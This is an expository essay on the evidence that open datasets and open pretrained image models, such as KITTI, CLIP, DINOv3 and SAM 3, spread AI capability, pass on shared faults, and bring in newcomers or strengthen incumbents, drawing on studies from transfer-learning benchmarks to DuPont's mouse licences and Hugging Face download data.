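The evidence that open datasets led to more research is strong. By 2024, KITTI's server had more than 70,000 registered accounts. The 2013 paper describing its data had 4,721 citations by one count and 5,438 by another, more than any other journal paper Sage published that year. Geiger says accuracy on some tasks improved more than tenfold. Caesar and colleagues report that later methods beat the best available at nuScenes' release by 40% using lidar and 81% using cameras.

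It seems safe to give KITTI a good share of the credit for this progress, because the benchmark let researchers see which methods worked and tens of thousands of people signed up to use it. Some of the progress would have happened anyway, since neural networks improved enormously in the same years and many driving systems used image models that other people had already trained. Nobody can measure KITTI's share exactly, because there is no way to observe how the field would have developed without it.

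It is harder to say whether open data enabled more firms to build self-driving systems. Geiger believes that KITTI had a significant effect on industry and says many industrial efforts build on published research, but he concedes that the effect is hard to quantify because companies keep their own research private. Nobody seems to have counted the firms that used an open dataset to start developing a product that eventually worked.

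The available evidence on the later stages of development suggests that open data stops helping early. Waymo describes its public data as "only a fraction" of what it trains on. Yoo and colleagues note that a company entering a new city needs more local data, adjustments to its model, safety tests and infrastructure. As of May 2026, Waymo itself served 11 American metropolitan areas, while the world has more than 12,000 cities. Open data can get a small team to a convincing demonstration, and NVIDIA's recent licences may take it somewhat further, but they are too new to have a track record.

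The evidence on safer cars is the weakest, partly because safety is hard to measure. Geiger puts the human death rate at about one for every 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet with the same rate would have a probability of e^(−*m*/100,000,000) of covering *m* miles without a death, which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A fleet would therefore need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be fairly confident that it was safer than human drivers on this measure. Showing that it was ten times safer would take about 3 billion miles, while Waymo's original test set contains 50 minutes of driving.

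Minor crashes are more common, so studying them gives an answer sooner. Yoo and colleagues cite a comparison between human drivers and Waymo's driverless cars over 56.7 million miles. But even a very favourable result for Waymo would be poor evidence that open data improves safety, because the company trains mostly on recordings it has never published. Waymo also warns researchers not to use its dataset to judge how any real vehicle performs, since the recordings mix human and automated driving without showing which is which. To connect open data with safety, someone would have to trace a method from a public benchmark to a particular car and show that the car then crashed less. The companies that could do this have not published the records needed.

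## How open pretrained image models spread capability

A driving dataset can teach a model where cars tend to go, but the model also has to learn what wheels, kerbs and shadows look like. Instead of teaching it this from scratch, most research groups download a pretrained network and adapt it to their own task, a method called transfer learning. For more than a decade, researchers have measured how much this helps. They have also found that the adapted network inherits the original's faults.

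### Training once and reusing the result

An image network consists mostly of a backbone, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called a feature. A small output layer then turns the feature into an answer. Transfer learning keeps the backbone and replaces the output layer.

1. A developer trains both parts on a large labelled collection such as ImageNet. Write *θ* for the weights of the backbone, and *W* and *b* for those of the output layer. The network gives each possible label *y* for a picture *x* a probability *p*(*y* | *x*). Over *N* pictures, training looks for the weights that minimise the loss

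   *L*(*θ*, *W*, *b*) = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

   where *yᵢ* is the correct label of picture *i*. A picture adds 0.69 to the sum if the network gives its correct label a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if the probability is only 5%.
2. A new user downloads the network, discards the old output layer and attaches a new one for the new classes, with random starting weights.
3. The user trains on the new pictures with the same loss. One option is to freeze the backbone, which means keeping *θ* fixed and adjusting only *W* and *b*. The other is to fine-tune, which means adjusting all three, usually in small steps so that the backbone keeps most of what it has learned.

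Freezing the backbone greatly reduces the training needed. A common size of backbone has about 86 million weights and produces a feature of 768 numbers for each picture. An output layer that sorts road signs into ten classes needs 768 × 10 weights plus 10 offsets, so the team trains only 7,690 numbers. Since the backbone never changes, the team can run each picture through it once and store the feature. A small output layer is also less likely to memorise a few hundred training pictures than a network with 86 million adjustable weights.

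Freezing the backbone means a system takes much less compute to train but no less to use, because the finished system still has to run the whole backbone on every new picture.

### The first shared networks

In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether features learned for one task were useful for others. They trained their own network using the design that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, froze its weights, and trained simple classifiers on its features.

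| Task | Best earlier method | Frozen ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 30 training pictures per category | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Bird species | 56.8% | 58.8%, or 65.0% with a method that locates the bird's parts |
| Types of place, 50 training pictures per category | 38.0% | 40.9% |

The gains are more impressive than they look, because the earlier methods for objects and places had combined several hand-designed features with elaborate classifiers. With one training picture per category, the frozen features still gave 33% accuracy on the everyday objects. The result for places is perhaps the most surprising, because the network had learned only to recognise objects.

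The network's features also worked better when the training and test images came from different cameras. Donahue and colleagues trained classifiers on product photographs from Amazon and tested them on webcam pictures. The classifier that used an older kind of feature was right 11% of the time, and the one that used the network's features was right 52% of the time.

The group released its code and weights so that others could extract features without training the network again. The code's successor, Caffe, was a faster software framework with a collection of trained models. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) explained in *Caffe* that reproducing a published result could take a researcher months, and they released the training recipes along with the weights. Anyone could use the code commercially, but the models were for academic and non-commercial use only.

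Within six months, researchers at Berkeley and other universities had used Caffe in many projects. People in robotics, neuroscience and astronomy had also adopted it. One group had trained a classifier on its features to recognise photographic styles such as "Vintage" and "Romantic".

Finding objects in a picture is harder than naming the picture's main subject, and training examples are scarcer because someone has to draw a box around every object. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) pretrained a network on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures that had labels but no boxes. They then replaced its 1,000-class output layer with one for 20 kinds of object plus background, and fine-tuned the network at a tenth of the original learning rate. To analyse a new picture, their system, R-CNN, picked out about 2,000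 regions that might contain an object, shrank or stretched each to a standard size, and classified each one using the features the network computed for it.

Average precision, the usual score for object detection, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. R-CNN scored 53.7 on a standard test, while a system that proposed regions the same way but used hand-designed features scored 35.1. Fine-tuning accounted for much of the gain. In a separate comparison, it raised the score from 46.2 to 54.2.

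Girshick and colleagues then downloaded the weights of a deeper network, designed at Oxford, from Caffe's online collection. They fine-tuned it in the same way, and their score rose from 58.5 to 66.0, although the new network took about seven times as long to run. The Berkeley group did not have to train the Oxford network from scratch, and it used the weights for a task that the network could not do by itself. Supporters of open release hope that capability will spread in this way.

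### How much pretraining contributes

By 2018 most vision researchers started from ImageNet weights, but it was unclear how much their results depended on those weights. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 network designs on 12 datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. They ran each design with its pretrained backbone frozen, with its pretrained weights fine-tuned, and with training from random weights.

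A network's accuracy on ImageNet correlated closely with its average accuracy on other datasets, at 0.99 with frozen backbones and 0.96 with fine-tuning. The correlation fell to 0.55 for the same designs trained from scratch, so a good design probably helps on its own, but much less reliably than with the learned weights. When a group published a better ImageNet network, other people could expect better results on their own tasks by switching to it.

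Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but sometimes by very little. The best network identified the make, model and year of cars with 93.3% accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. ImageNet has more pictures of cars than the dataset for this task, but it sorts them into only 10 classes, such as "sports car", while the task had 196. Training from scratch needed only 16 pictures per class to match fine-tuning at identifying types of aircraft.

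Even then, pretraining saved time. Kornblith and colleagues found that one network needed an average of 26 passes through the data to get close to its best accuracy when fine-tuned, and 444 when trained from scratch.

He, Girshick and Dollár challenged pretraining more strongly in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018). They trained object detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with about seven labelled objects per picture, and let the networks that started from random weights train much longer than usual.

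| COCO training pictures | Score from scratch | Score from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Kaiming He and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining made no real difference to a network's final score when it was then trained on 10,000 pictures or more. Earlier comparisons had favoured pretraining partly because researchers stopped training too soon. On the full dataset, a shorter training run gave 36.8 from scratch and 40.3 with pretraining, but the gap vanished when both networks trained three times as long. With only 1,000 pictures, the network trained from scratch learned the training set just as well but did much worse on new pictures. Even after the researchers searched for better settings, it scored only 5.4.

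The result depends on more than the number of pictures. On another dataset with about 15,000 pictures but fewer objects in each, training from scratch never caught up with pretraining, scoring 77.6 against 82.7.

Together, the two studies suggest that ImageNet weights mainly make up for data and computing time that a user lacks. They matter most to a hospital with 500 labelled scans or a student with one graphics processor, and least to a company that can label 100,000 pictures of its own. Kaiming He and colleagues estimated that training from scratch took roughly as much computation as pretraining and fine-tuning combined. When the weights are shared, only one group has to do the pretraining, and everyone else can start from fine-tuning.

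The same researchers warned that pretraining costs money because somebody has to collect and label the pictures, and they thought the money would often be better spent labelling pictures for the task itself. That was reasonable advice about ImageNet, with its 1.28 million labelled photographs, but developers have since found ways to train on over a thousand times as many pictures without labelling them by hand.

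### CLIP and its reproductions

Developers can avoid labelling images by training on captions that people have already written. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from about 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026). It has one network for pictures and another for text, and both produce features of the same length, so a program can measure how similar a picture is to a caption.

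In training, CLIP gets a batch of *N* pictures with their *N* captions. If *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, the loss for picture *i* is

−log ( exp(*sᵢᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sᵢⱼ*) )

and training uses the same loss in the other direction, from captions to pictures. Suppose a picture of a tram has a similarity of 2 to its own caption, and of 1 and 0 to the two other captions in the batch. The model gives the right caption a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 67%, and the loss is 0.41. To reduce it, training pulls the matching pair together and pushes the others apart.

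An open pretrained model that compares images with text can remove the need for an output layer. Someone who wants to tell trams from buses can write a short caption for each and choose whichever the model scores as closer to the picture. This takes no further training, though a trained layer will often be more accurate.

OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not its training pairs, so others tried to rebuild it. According to *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025), the first open-source attempt was OpenCLIP, trained on the public LAION dataset. MetaCLIP followed CLIP's procedure closely to reproduce its results, and SigLIP changed the loss function.

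Later developers kept CLIP's basic approach but trained on far more data. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder each used more than 40 billion image-text pairs, about a hundred times as many as CLIP. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that plenty of good data and computing power matter most for a leading model. Outsiders reproduced CLIP using a published method and a public dataset, but few could repeat the training of these later models at full scale.

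### DINOv3 and SAM 3

Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, learned without captions or labels. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and used the previous model, DINOv2, to group similar ones. They sampled evenly across the groups so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones, which left 1.689 billion pictures. They also added pictures similar to those in selected datasets, as well as public collections including ImageNet and a set of street photographs.

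Selecting the training pictures improved accuracy in shorter test runs. A model trained on unselected pictures identified plant and animal species with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for one trained on the final mixture.

DINOv3's training uses two versions of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The program cuts several pieces from one picture, and the student has to produce an output for a small piece that matches the teacher's output for a larger one. If one piece shows a dog's ear and the other shows the whole dog, the student can match them only by learning that they belong together. A second part of the loss hides patches of the picture and asks the student to predict the teacher's features for them. A third spreads the features out so that the network cannot give every picture the same answer:

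*L* = *L*(whole picture) + *L*(patches) + 0.1 × *L*(spread)

The full DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion weights, so Meta also distilled it into smaller models that more people can run. Meta published all of these models and the training code, but not the Instagram pictures it was trained on, so DINOv3 is open-weight but not fully open. Meta wrote the licence itself, as it did for SAM 3, and allows commercial use under certain conditions.

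DINOv3 reached an average precision of 66.1 on COCO with its backbone frozen. The best detector that He and colleagues trained from scratch in 2018 scored 50.9. The other parts of detectors also improved in the seven years between these results, so the backbone does not explain the whole difference. But DINOv3's result weakens the case for training from scratch, since a detector with a frozen backbone can now outperform specialised, fully fine-tuned systems.

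In November 2025, Meta released SAM 3, a model that outlines objects. Its predecessor needed a person to click on an object or draw a box around it. With SAM 3, a user can type a phrase such as "ripe apples" and the model looks for everything that matches, as *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains. People and AI models labeled its training data together. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that the model performs twice as well as earlier systems on a benchmark that Meta built for the task, but that it struggles with terms outside its training.

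Meta released an update, SAM 3.1, in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] '샘 3.1' 꺼낸 메타, 멀티모달 승부수…비전 AI '속도·비용' 장벽 낮췄다* reports that the update handles up to 16 objects in one pass, where the earlier version handled each separately. This roughly doubles its speed on video, to 32 frames a second on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Meta uses the technology in its own products, for example to show Facebook Marketplace shoppers how furniture would look in a room. The model still needs extra training for specialised medical and scientific images.

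Researchers outside Meta have applied these models to medicine, biology and robotics. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses DINOv3's features to outline structures in medical images from only a few labelled examples, a setting where the 2018 experiments suggest the benefit should be largest. Meta (2026) describes how Wolfgang Pernice at Columbia University has adapted DINO models to study how rare diseases change the appearance of cells. Older methods required researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) describes a robotics project at the University of Pittsburgh that uses both DINOv3 and SAM 3. The team plans to demonstrate a robot that helps a person eat.

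The medical projects suggest that specialists can adapt a general image model to a problem its developer never trained it for. They are not yet evidence that patients benefit, because Meta describes them as early-stage and funds some of this research.

### One path into driving

A research group at Valeo, a French maker of car parts, built a driving model on the smallest version of Meta's DINOv2 (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, *Driving on Registers*, 2026). Meta had trained this backbone on about 142 million selected internet pictures.

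The backbone divides each camera picture into small patches and produces a feature for each. Four cameras give about 16,000 features at a time, too many to process quickly when the system has to compare dozens of possible paths. Kirby and colleagues therefore added 16 extra features per camera, called registers, and trained them to collect the information the planner needs. The planner then works from 64 features for the whole scene. One part of the model uses them to propose 64 paths. Another scores each path for qualities such as safety, comfort and progress, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

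They adapted the backbone with a method called LoRA, which lies between freezing and full fine-tuning. It leaves each original table of weights *W*₀ unchanged and adds a correction made from two much thinner tables:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

For a 384 by 384 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts all 147,456. LoRA adjusts 24,576 if *B* is 384 by 32 and *A* is 32 by 384. Adapting the backbone in the Valeo model took about 0.6 million extra weights, compared with about 23 million in the backbone.

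Kirby and colleagues varied the starting weights and how they trained the backbone. Scores are out of 100, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and credit for comfort and progress.

| Starting weights | Training of the backbone | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Not specified separately | 70.1 |
| ImageNet, larger version | LoRA | 87.5 |
| DINOv2 | LoRA | 90.0 |
| DINOv2 | Frozen, except for the registers | 84.4 |
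| DINOv2 | Full fine-tuning | 88.4 |

The 20-point advantage over random weights probably exaggerates what DINOv2 contributed. The models in these comparisons made only ten passes through the data, and He and colleagues had shown that a network trained from scratch needs much longer to catch up with a pretrained one. If Kirby and colleagues also used LoRA for the random backbone, most of its random weights could not change during training. The 2.5-point gain over ImageNet weights is a fairer measure of what a newer backbone adds, because both networks were pretrained.

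The final model scored 93.7 on the NAVSIM benchmark, and 94.6 with extra synthetic training data, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. But other traffic in this test does not react to the car. In a closed-loop simulator built from scenes in four datasets, including KITTI-360, nuScenes and Waymo's, the model scored higher than the other systems tested but completed only about half of the route on average. Open weights helped a company's researchers build a competitive planner of about 40 million weights using four graphics processors, but the planner is far from ready for the road.

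The training data were open too, since NAVSIM comes from Motional's nuPlan recordings. Valeo's researchers could therefore start with Meta's pretrained image model and Motional's examples of how people drive, and focus on connecting the two.

### Faults that travel with the weights

Systems that share a backbone may share its mistakes. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) notes that three well-known families of models for estimating depth and shape, MoGe, VGGT and Depth Anything, all benefit substantially from DINO weights. The three families have different names and developers, so a customer might reasonably think they are independent.

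Sharing a pretrained backbone matters most when one system is supposed to catch another's errors. Suppose a carmaker installs two pedestrian detectors, and each misses one pedestrian in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. If they use the same backbone and fail on the same pictures, both will miss one pedestrian in 100, and the second detector adds nothing. Real pairs probably fall between these extremes, since developers train the rest of each system differently.

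Kornblith and colleagues found, by accident, some of the clearest evidence that published weights can pass on faults. When they first tried ImageNet weights published by other groups, some highly accurate networks had surprisingly poor features. The cause was four training choices that developers had copied from one family of networks to others. Together, these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%, but they made the frozen features worse by about as much as switching from the best of the 16 networks to the worst. Anyone who chose a network by its ImageNet score would have missed the problem. Fine-tuning removed most of the damage, so the people most affected were those who could train only an output layer.

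Newer backbones also have weaknesses. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests many open backbones, including recent ones such as MetaCLIP 2, EUPE and Pixio, by connecting them to language models that answer questions about pictures. With the same small language model, DINOv3 scored 11.9 on questions about text in photographs, while a smaller version of MetaCLIP 2, which learned from captions, scored 21.1. DINOv3 did better on several tests about objects and scenes, and the two had nearly the same average score.

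DINOv3 has trouble understanding written words, probably because it was trained on many pictures of words without captions to connect them with their meaning. A team that chose it because it outlines objects very well might not discover this weakness until its system had to read a handwritten "road closed" sign.

DINOv2 already had registers, which Meta had added for a different purpose. Kirby and colleagues scored 88.1 when they reused these registers for driving, and 89.7 when they used the same number of new, randomly initialised ones. They suspect the old registers were too specialised for their original job to be a good starting point.

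Less convincing evidence also suggests that DINOv2 captures street geometry poorly. *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving* (2025) tested a planner with a small DINOv2 backbone on Waymo's data. Its predicted position was off by 0.21 metres after one second and 2.31 metres after five. The paper's own method, which combines the cameras into a three-dimensional representation, did significantly better. The paper attributes this to the backbone's lack of geometric awareness. But *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* finds rich geometric knowledge in DINOv3, and the Valeo planner did well with DINOv2. The problem may be partly in how a system extracts information from the backbone rather than in the weights.

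Faults can also pass from one generation of models to the next. DINOv2 helped choose the training pictures for DINOv3, so if it could not tell two kinds of scene apart, the even sampling might have neglected one of them. *OPUS* (2026), an object detector, is designed to use a backbone such as DINOv3 for features and a model such as SAM 3 to produce training labels. If SAM 3 consistently missed an unfamiliar kind of ambulance, a detector trained on its labels might learn to treat that ambulance as background. Neither the DINOv3 paper nor *OPUS* measures how often such faults are passed on.

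These experiments also don't settle how backbones perform across different people and places. DINOv3's developers balanced their data by what the pictures looked like, but they could choose only from public Instagram posts. Someone who adapts the model for rural clinics or unmarked roads should test it there, whatever its average score.

### Whether shared faults are easier to fix

Supporters of shared models can reply that a shared fault is easier to find than a hundred separate ones, and that one fix can help everyone. The history of DINO partly supports this argument.

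Users of early vision transformers, the type of network behind DINOv2 and DINOv3, noticed that a few image patches produced abnormally large features, which spoiled the network's map of the picture. In 2024 researchers found that adding registers, which are extra input tokens, fixed this. Other groups later got the same effect without retraining the network.

A different fault appeared during long training runs. The network got better at naming pictures and worse at locating things within them, because patches that had nothing to do with one another began to look alike. DINOv2 had a mild form of this fault, and it became serious in the larger DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues fixed it with a method they call Gram anchoring. They take the features of all the patches in a picture, scaled to the same length, and arrange them as the rows of a table *X*. The product *XXᵀ* then contains the similarity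 of every patch to every other. Training adds a penalty when these similarities drift away from those of an earlier, healthier version of the network:

*L*(Gram) = ‖*X*(now) *X*(now)ᵀ − *X*(earlier) *X*(earlier)ᵀ‖²

If a patch of road and a patch of sky had a similarity of 0.1 in the earlier version and have 0.6 now, that pair adds (0.6 − 0.1)², or 0.25, to the penalty. The features can change as long as the similarities stay about the same. The method repaired even badly damaged features, and the scores for locating things improved within 10,000 training steps. To improve it further, Siméoni and colleagues borrowed from Wysoczańska and colleagues, who had shown that averaging patches could clean up noisy features.

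Researchers found these faults and shared the remedies, but Meta's staff did much of the work. Several of the people who introduced registers also co-wrote *DINOv3*. Outsiders can repair a backbone by adding to it or adapting it, as Valeo's researchers did with their new registers. Correcting a fault that comes from the original training may require repeating that training, which for DINOv3 would take a comparable collection of images and a cluster of 256 graphics processors.

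The repair also has to reach people who already use the old weights. Kirby and colleagues published their planner about five months after DINOv3 came out, and it still used DINOv2. They may have had good reasons, since a new backbone produces different features and everything trained on the old ones must be retrained. Retraining may take a research group a few days on four processors. A carmaker would also have to repeat its safety tests, and might prefer to keep an old backbone whose faults it already knows.

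## Does openness bring in newcomers or strengthen the leaders?

Valeo's planner shows how much work an established company can save by starting from someone else's weights. Supporters of open release also expect it to bring in people who could not otherwise have taken part. The best evidence that openness can do this comes from research on laboratory mice. Studies of AI releases also find many new users, but suggest that much of the benefit goes to organisations that already have expertise, data or computing power.

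### Why citations and downloads cannot settle the question

KITTI's thousands of citations don't show that openness attracted anyone. Researchers may have cited it because it was a good dataset, or because computer vision was growing so fast that every well-known dataset gained citations. Measuring the effect of openness would require knowing how many people would have used the same dataset if its makers had restricted access. Citation counts also don't distinguish new research groups from established ones.

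Downloads are harder still to interpret, because software makes many of them automatically. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which downloads an old Meta model that hardly anybody uses during routine tests. They therefore counted at most one download per user per day and, for many comparisons, ignored downloads of models more than a year old. This gives a better measure of popularity, but a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers still counts only once.

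### What happened when DuPont opened access to its mice

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) examines a natural experiment in genetics. A natural experiment is an event that researchers did not arrange and that changes conditions for some people or things but not for similar ones. Scientists study diseases in mice whose genes they have altered, and in the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making such mice, Cre-lox and Onco. A laboratory that wanted one of these mice had to report its progress to DuPont every year, limit informal sharing with colleagues, and give DuPont a share of the revenue from any resulting commercial product.

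After years of protest, DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) covering Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and Onco mice in July 1999. Academic researchers could get the mice under a simple, free licence, and DuPont gave up its claims on their later discoveries. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, distributed the mice.

Nothing changed for two other types of mice, which Murray and colleagues used as a comparison group. The University of Utah had a patent on "knock-out" mice, in which scientists switch off a chosen gene, but never enforced it. Nobody had patented the second type, mice with natural mutations.

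Each new mouse has a scientific article that describes it, and researchers who use the mouse normally cite that article. The study covered 2,171 mice, of which 28 were Cre-lox and 102 were Onco, and followed 432,083 citations up to 2006. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how citations changed for the opened mice with how they changed for the others. In its simplest form,

effect = (opened mice, after ÷ before) ÷ (comparison mice, after ÷ before)

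Suppose articles on the opened mice got 12 citations a year both before and after the agreements, while articles on the comparison mice fell from 20 to 15.4 because they were getting old. Without the agreements, citations to the articles on the opened mice would probably have fallen by the same 23%, to about 9.2 a year. They stayed at 12, so the estimated effect of the agreements is an increase of about 30%.

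Murray and colleagues made this comparison with a statistical model. Leaving out a two-year transition period, it sets the expected citations to article *j* in year *t* at

exp(*γⱼ* + *βₜ* + *δ* + *Ψ* × *openⱼₜ*)

Here *γⱼ* stands for the article's own popularity, *βₜ* for the year and *δ* for the article's age. The last term applies only to opened mice after the transition. The estimate of *Ψ* was 0.264, and e^0.264 is 1.30, so the agreements increased citations by 30%.

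| Citations to the opened mice | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| In the first three years after the transition | +22% |
| In later years | +43% |
| By senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| By senior authors who had | +13%, which could be chance |
| From institutions that had not cited the mouse before | +27% |
| From institutions that had | +13% |

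The research also became more varied. Keywords for topics that no earlier article citing the same mouse had covered rose by 26%, while familiar ones did not increase. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) suggests that expensive access favours ideas that have already worked, because laboratories hesitate to pay a high price to test an unusual idea that may lead nowhere.

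The two agreements had different effects. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to obtain, and after their release, citations in basic research journals more than doubled while those in applied journals did not change. Researchers could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, but they risked a lawsuit if they used them without a licence. The agreement on Onco mice mainly freed researchers from DuPont's claims on their results, and citations in applied journals rose by 57%. This suggests that licence terms can hold back research even when the material is easy to get.

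In the published version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) report that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is evidence against the common objection that nobody will create new things if others can use them cheaply.

Only 130 of the mice became more open, so the year-by-year estimates are imprecise, though they show no significant rise in citations before the agreements. Authors counted as "new" if they were new to a particular mouse, so some may have been eminent professors with large laboratories. Even so, this is much better evidence than a popular dataset's citation count, because there was a comparison group and the change was largely unexpected.

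### How far mice resemble datasets and weights

The result probably applies best to research datasets. Engineering a mouse from scratch took at least 18 months, and Geiger spent about a year just configuring KITTI's car, so sharing saves newcomers a long and expensive first step. The KITTI and nuScenes licences also resemble the DuPont agreements, since they give academics free access without opening the material to business.

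Small pretrained image models also fit the comparison with laboratory mice well, because a student with one graphics processor can use them much as a small laboratory can use a mouse from a supplier. The largest language models fit it less well, because a group that cannot afford the hardware to run them cannot use even a free copy.

The mouse study also provides almost no evidence about companies. The agreements applied to academic research, and 97.5% of the citing articles had at least one author at a public institution. The study shows that openness can bring more academics into a line of research, but not that it leads to more start-ups or weakens an established firm.

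The finding about new mice also doesn't settle whether AI companies would keep training models if they had to publish them. Academic scientists make mice mainly because they need them for research, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model usually needs to earn the money back.

### Many users can depend on few suppliers

Openness can bring in users and still leave a few institutions supplying much of what they use. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied 43,140 uses of datasets in 26,535 papers, using data from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets machine-learning papers used. They credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

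They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If *n* datasets have *x*₁, *x*₂, … *xₙ* uses, and the average is *x̄*, then

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Koch and colleagues multiplied this by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For three datasets with 8, 1 and 1 uses, the formula gives 28/60, or 0.47, and the correction raises it to 0.70.

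The coefficient had reached 0.60 by 2020 within a typical research task, such as recognising faces. Koch and colleagues estimated that it had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of each task, though the trend was weaker in language research. The coefficient across institutions exceeded 0.80.

Researchers had plenty of other datasets to choose from. In most tasks, at least 62.5% of the different datasets in use had been made for that task. Yet in most tasks, papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks at least 57.8% of the time. Researchers in other fields, like the makers of driving datasets, kept producing data that few people used.

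Open release can widen access and concentrate use at the same time. Suppose 100 groups divide their work evenly among ten datasets. A company then publishes a much larger one, and 900 groups that could never afford to collect their own data begin to use it. The field now has ten times as many groups, and one dataset accounts for 90% of the use.

Koch and colleagues recognise both effects. A rich institution that pays to collect and label data lowers the cost of entry for everyone else. It also gains prestige and influence over what other people study, a "Matthew effect" in which the rich get richer. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government had entirely funded four of the eight leading datasets. Those sponsors may care less about privacy than the people in the photographs do.

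The study did not compare open datasets with closed ones, so it cannot establish whether openness caused the concentration. It does show that free access alone does not spread influence evenly.

### TensorFlow and the value of what stays scarce

In November 2015, Google released TensorFlow, the software it used to build and train neural networks. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) lists Google's reported motives as wider adoption, improvements from outsiders and recruitment.

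In *Engineering value*, Rock (2022) treated the release as a natural experiment because few people had expected it. Training neural networks had been a rare skill, but far more people began listing AI skills on LinkedIn after the release. Rock used more than 180 million LinkedIn job records and 52 million skill records to estimate how much AI skill each publicly traded company had, then compared how the companies' market values changed.

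Companies that had invested in AI early gained more. Among firms with assets that complement AI, each 1% increase in exposure to AI skills was associated with about $11 million more in market value after the release. Rock also tested several related skills as a check and found no similar pattern.

The companies did not become measurably more productive at the time, so Rock looked for another explanation. He suggests that when a skill becomes cheaper, the things that make it useful become more valuable. For example, a bank with twenty years of transaction records benefits when it can easily hire people to train models on them, while a newly trained engineer still needs an employer that has such records. If TensorFlow made AI skills more common, owners of scarce data and established businesses could capture much of the benefit without writing any of the software.

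This study is the clearest evidence that an open AI release strengthened companies that were already ahead, but it doesn't show that newcomers lost. It covered only publicly traded companies, so it could not detect gains at small start-ups. Market values also reflect investors' expectations, which may have been wrong. Other technology companies were releasing similar software, so TensorFlow may not explain all of the gains.

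Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, used LinkedIn career histories from 2007 to 2019 to study how the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning (the use of large neural networks that learn from data) affected who starts companies. In the industries most exposed to AI, the breakthrough had almost no overall effect on how many people founded companies, but it raised the yearly probability of founding one by 58% among people with research experience. The effect was greatest for those with 5 to 14 years of expertise.

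Yan and Zhou studied a technical advance rather than openness. But researchers were sharing datasets, code and ImageNet weights for much of this period, and most of the people who founded companies based on the new methods already understood them. Free materials may therefore lead to new firms without giving much help to people who lack the expertise to use them.

There is less direct evidence about language model weights. Habibi (2025) studied the release of Meta's LLaMA and found that researchers who worked on language models contributed more to projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. He cautions that his results cannot support strong claims about cause and effect. The results also concern people who were already in the field.

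### Downloads spread out, then began to concentrate again

Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to its complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which covered 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. One of their measures of concentration is the sum of the squares of each developer's share of downloads. A developer with half of all downloads adds 0.25, while fifty developers with 1% each add only 0.005 together, so the measure mostly reflects the size of the leaders.

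Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. After Stability AI and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, thousands of people began making versions for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads held by developers outside the top twenty grew from 20% to more than half. Companies' share fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%.

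Much of this activity depended on open weights, because people could not have modified and redistributed Stable Diffusion without them. The records can't show how many of these people were new to AI, and ChatGPT's arrival a few months later would have drawn many people to the subject anyway. The activity is still good evidence that open weights let outsiders contribute something of their own, even if a new artistic style is much easier to make than a new image generator.

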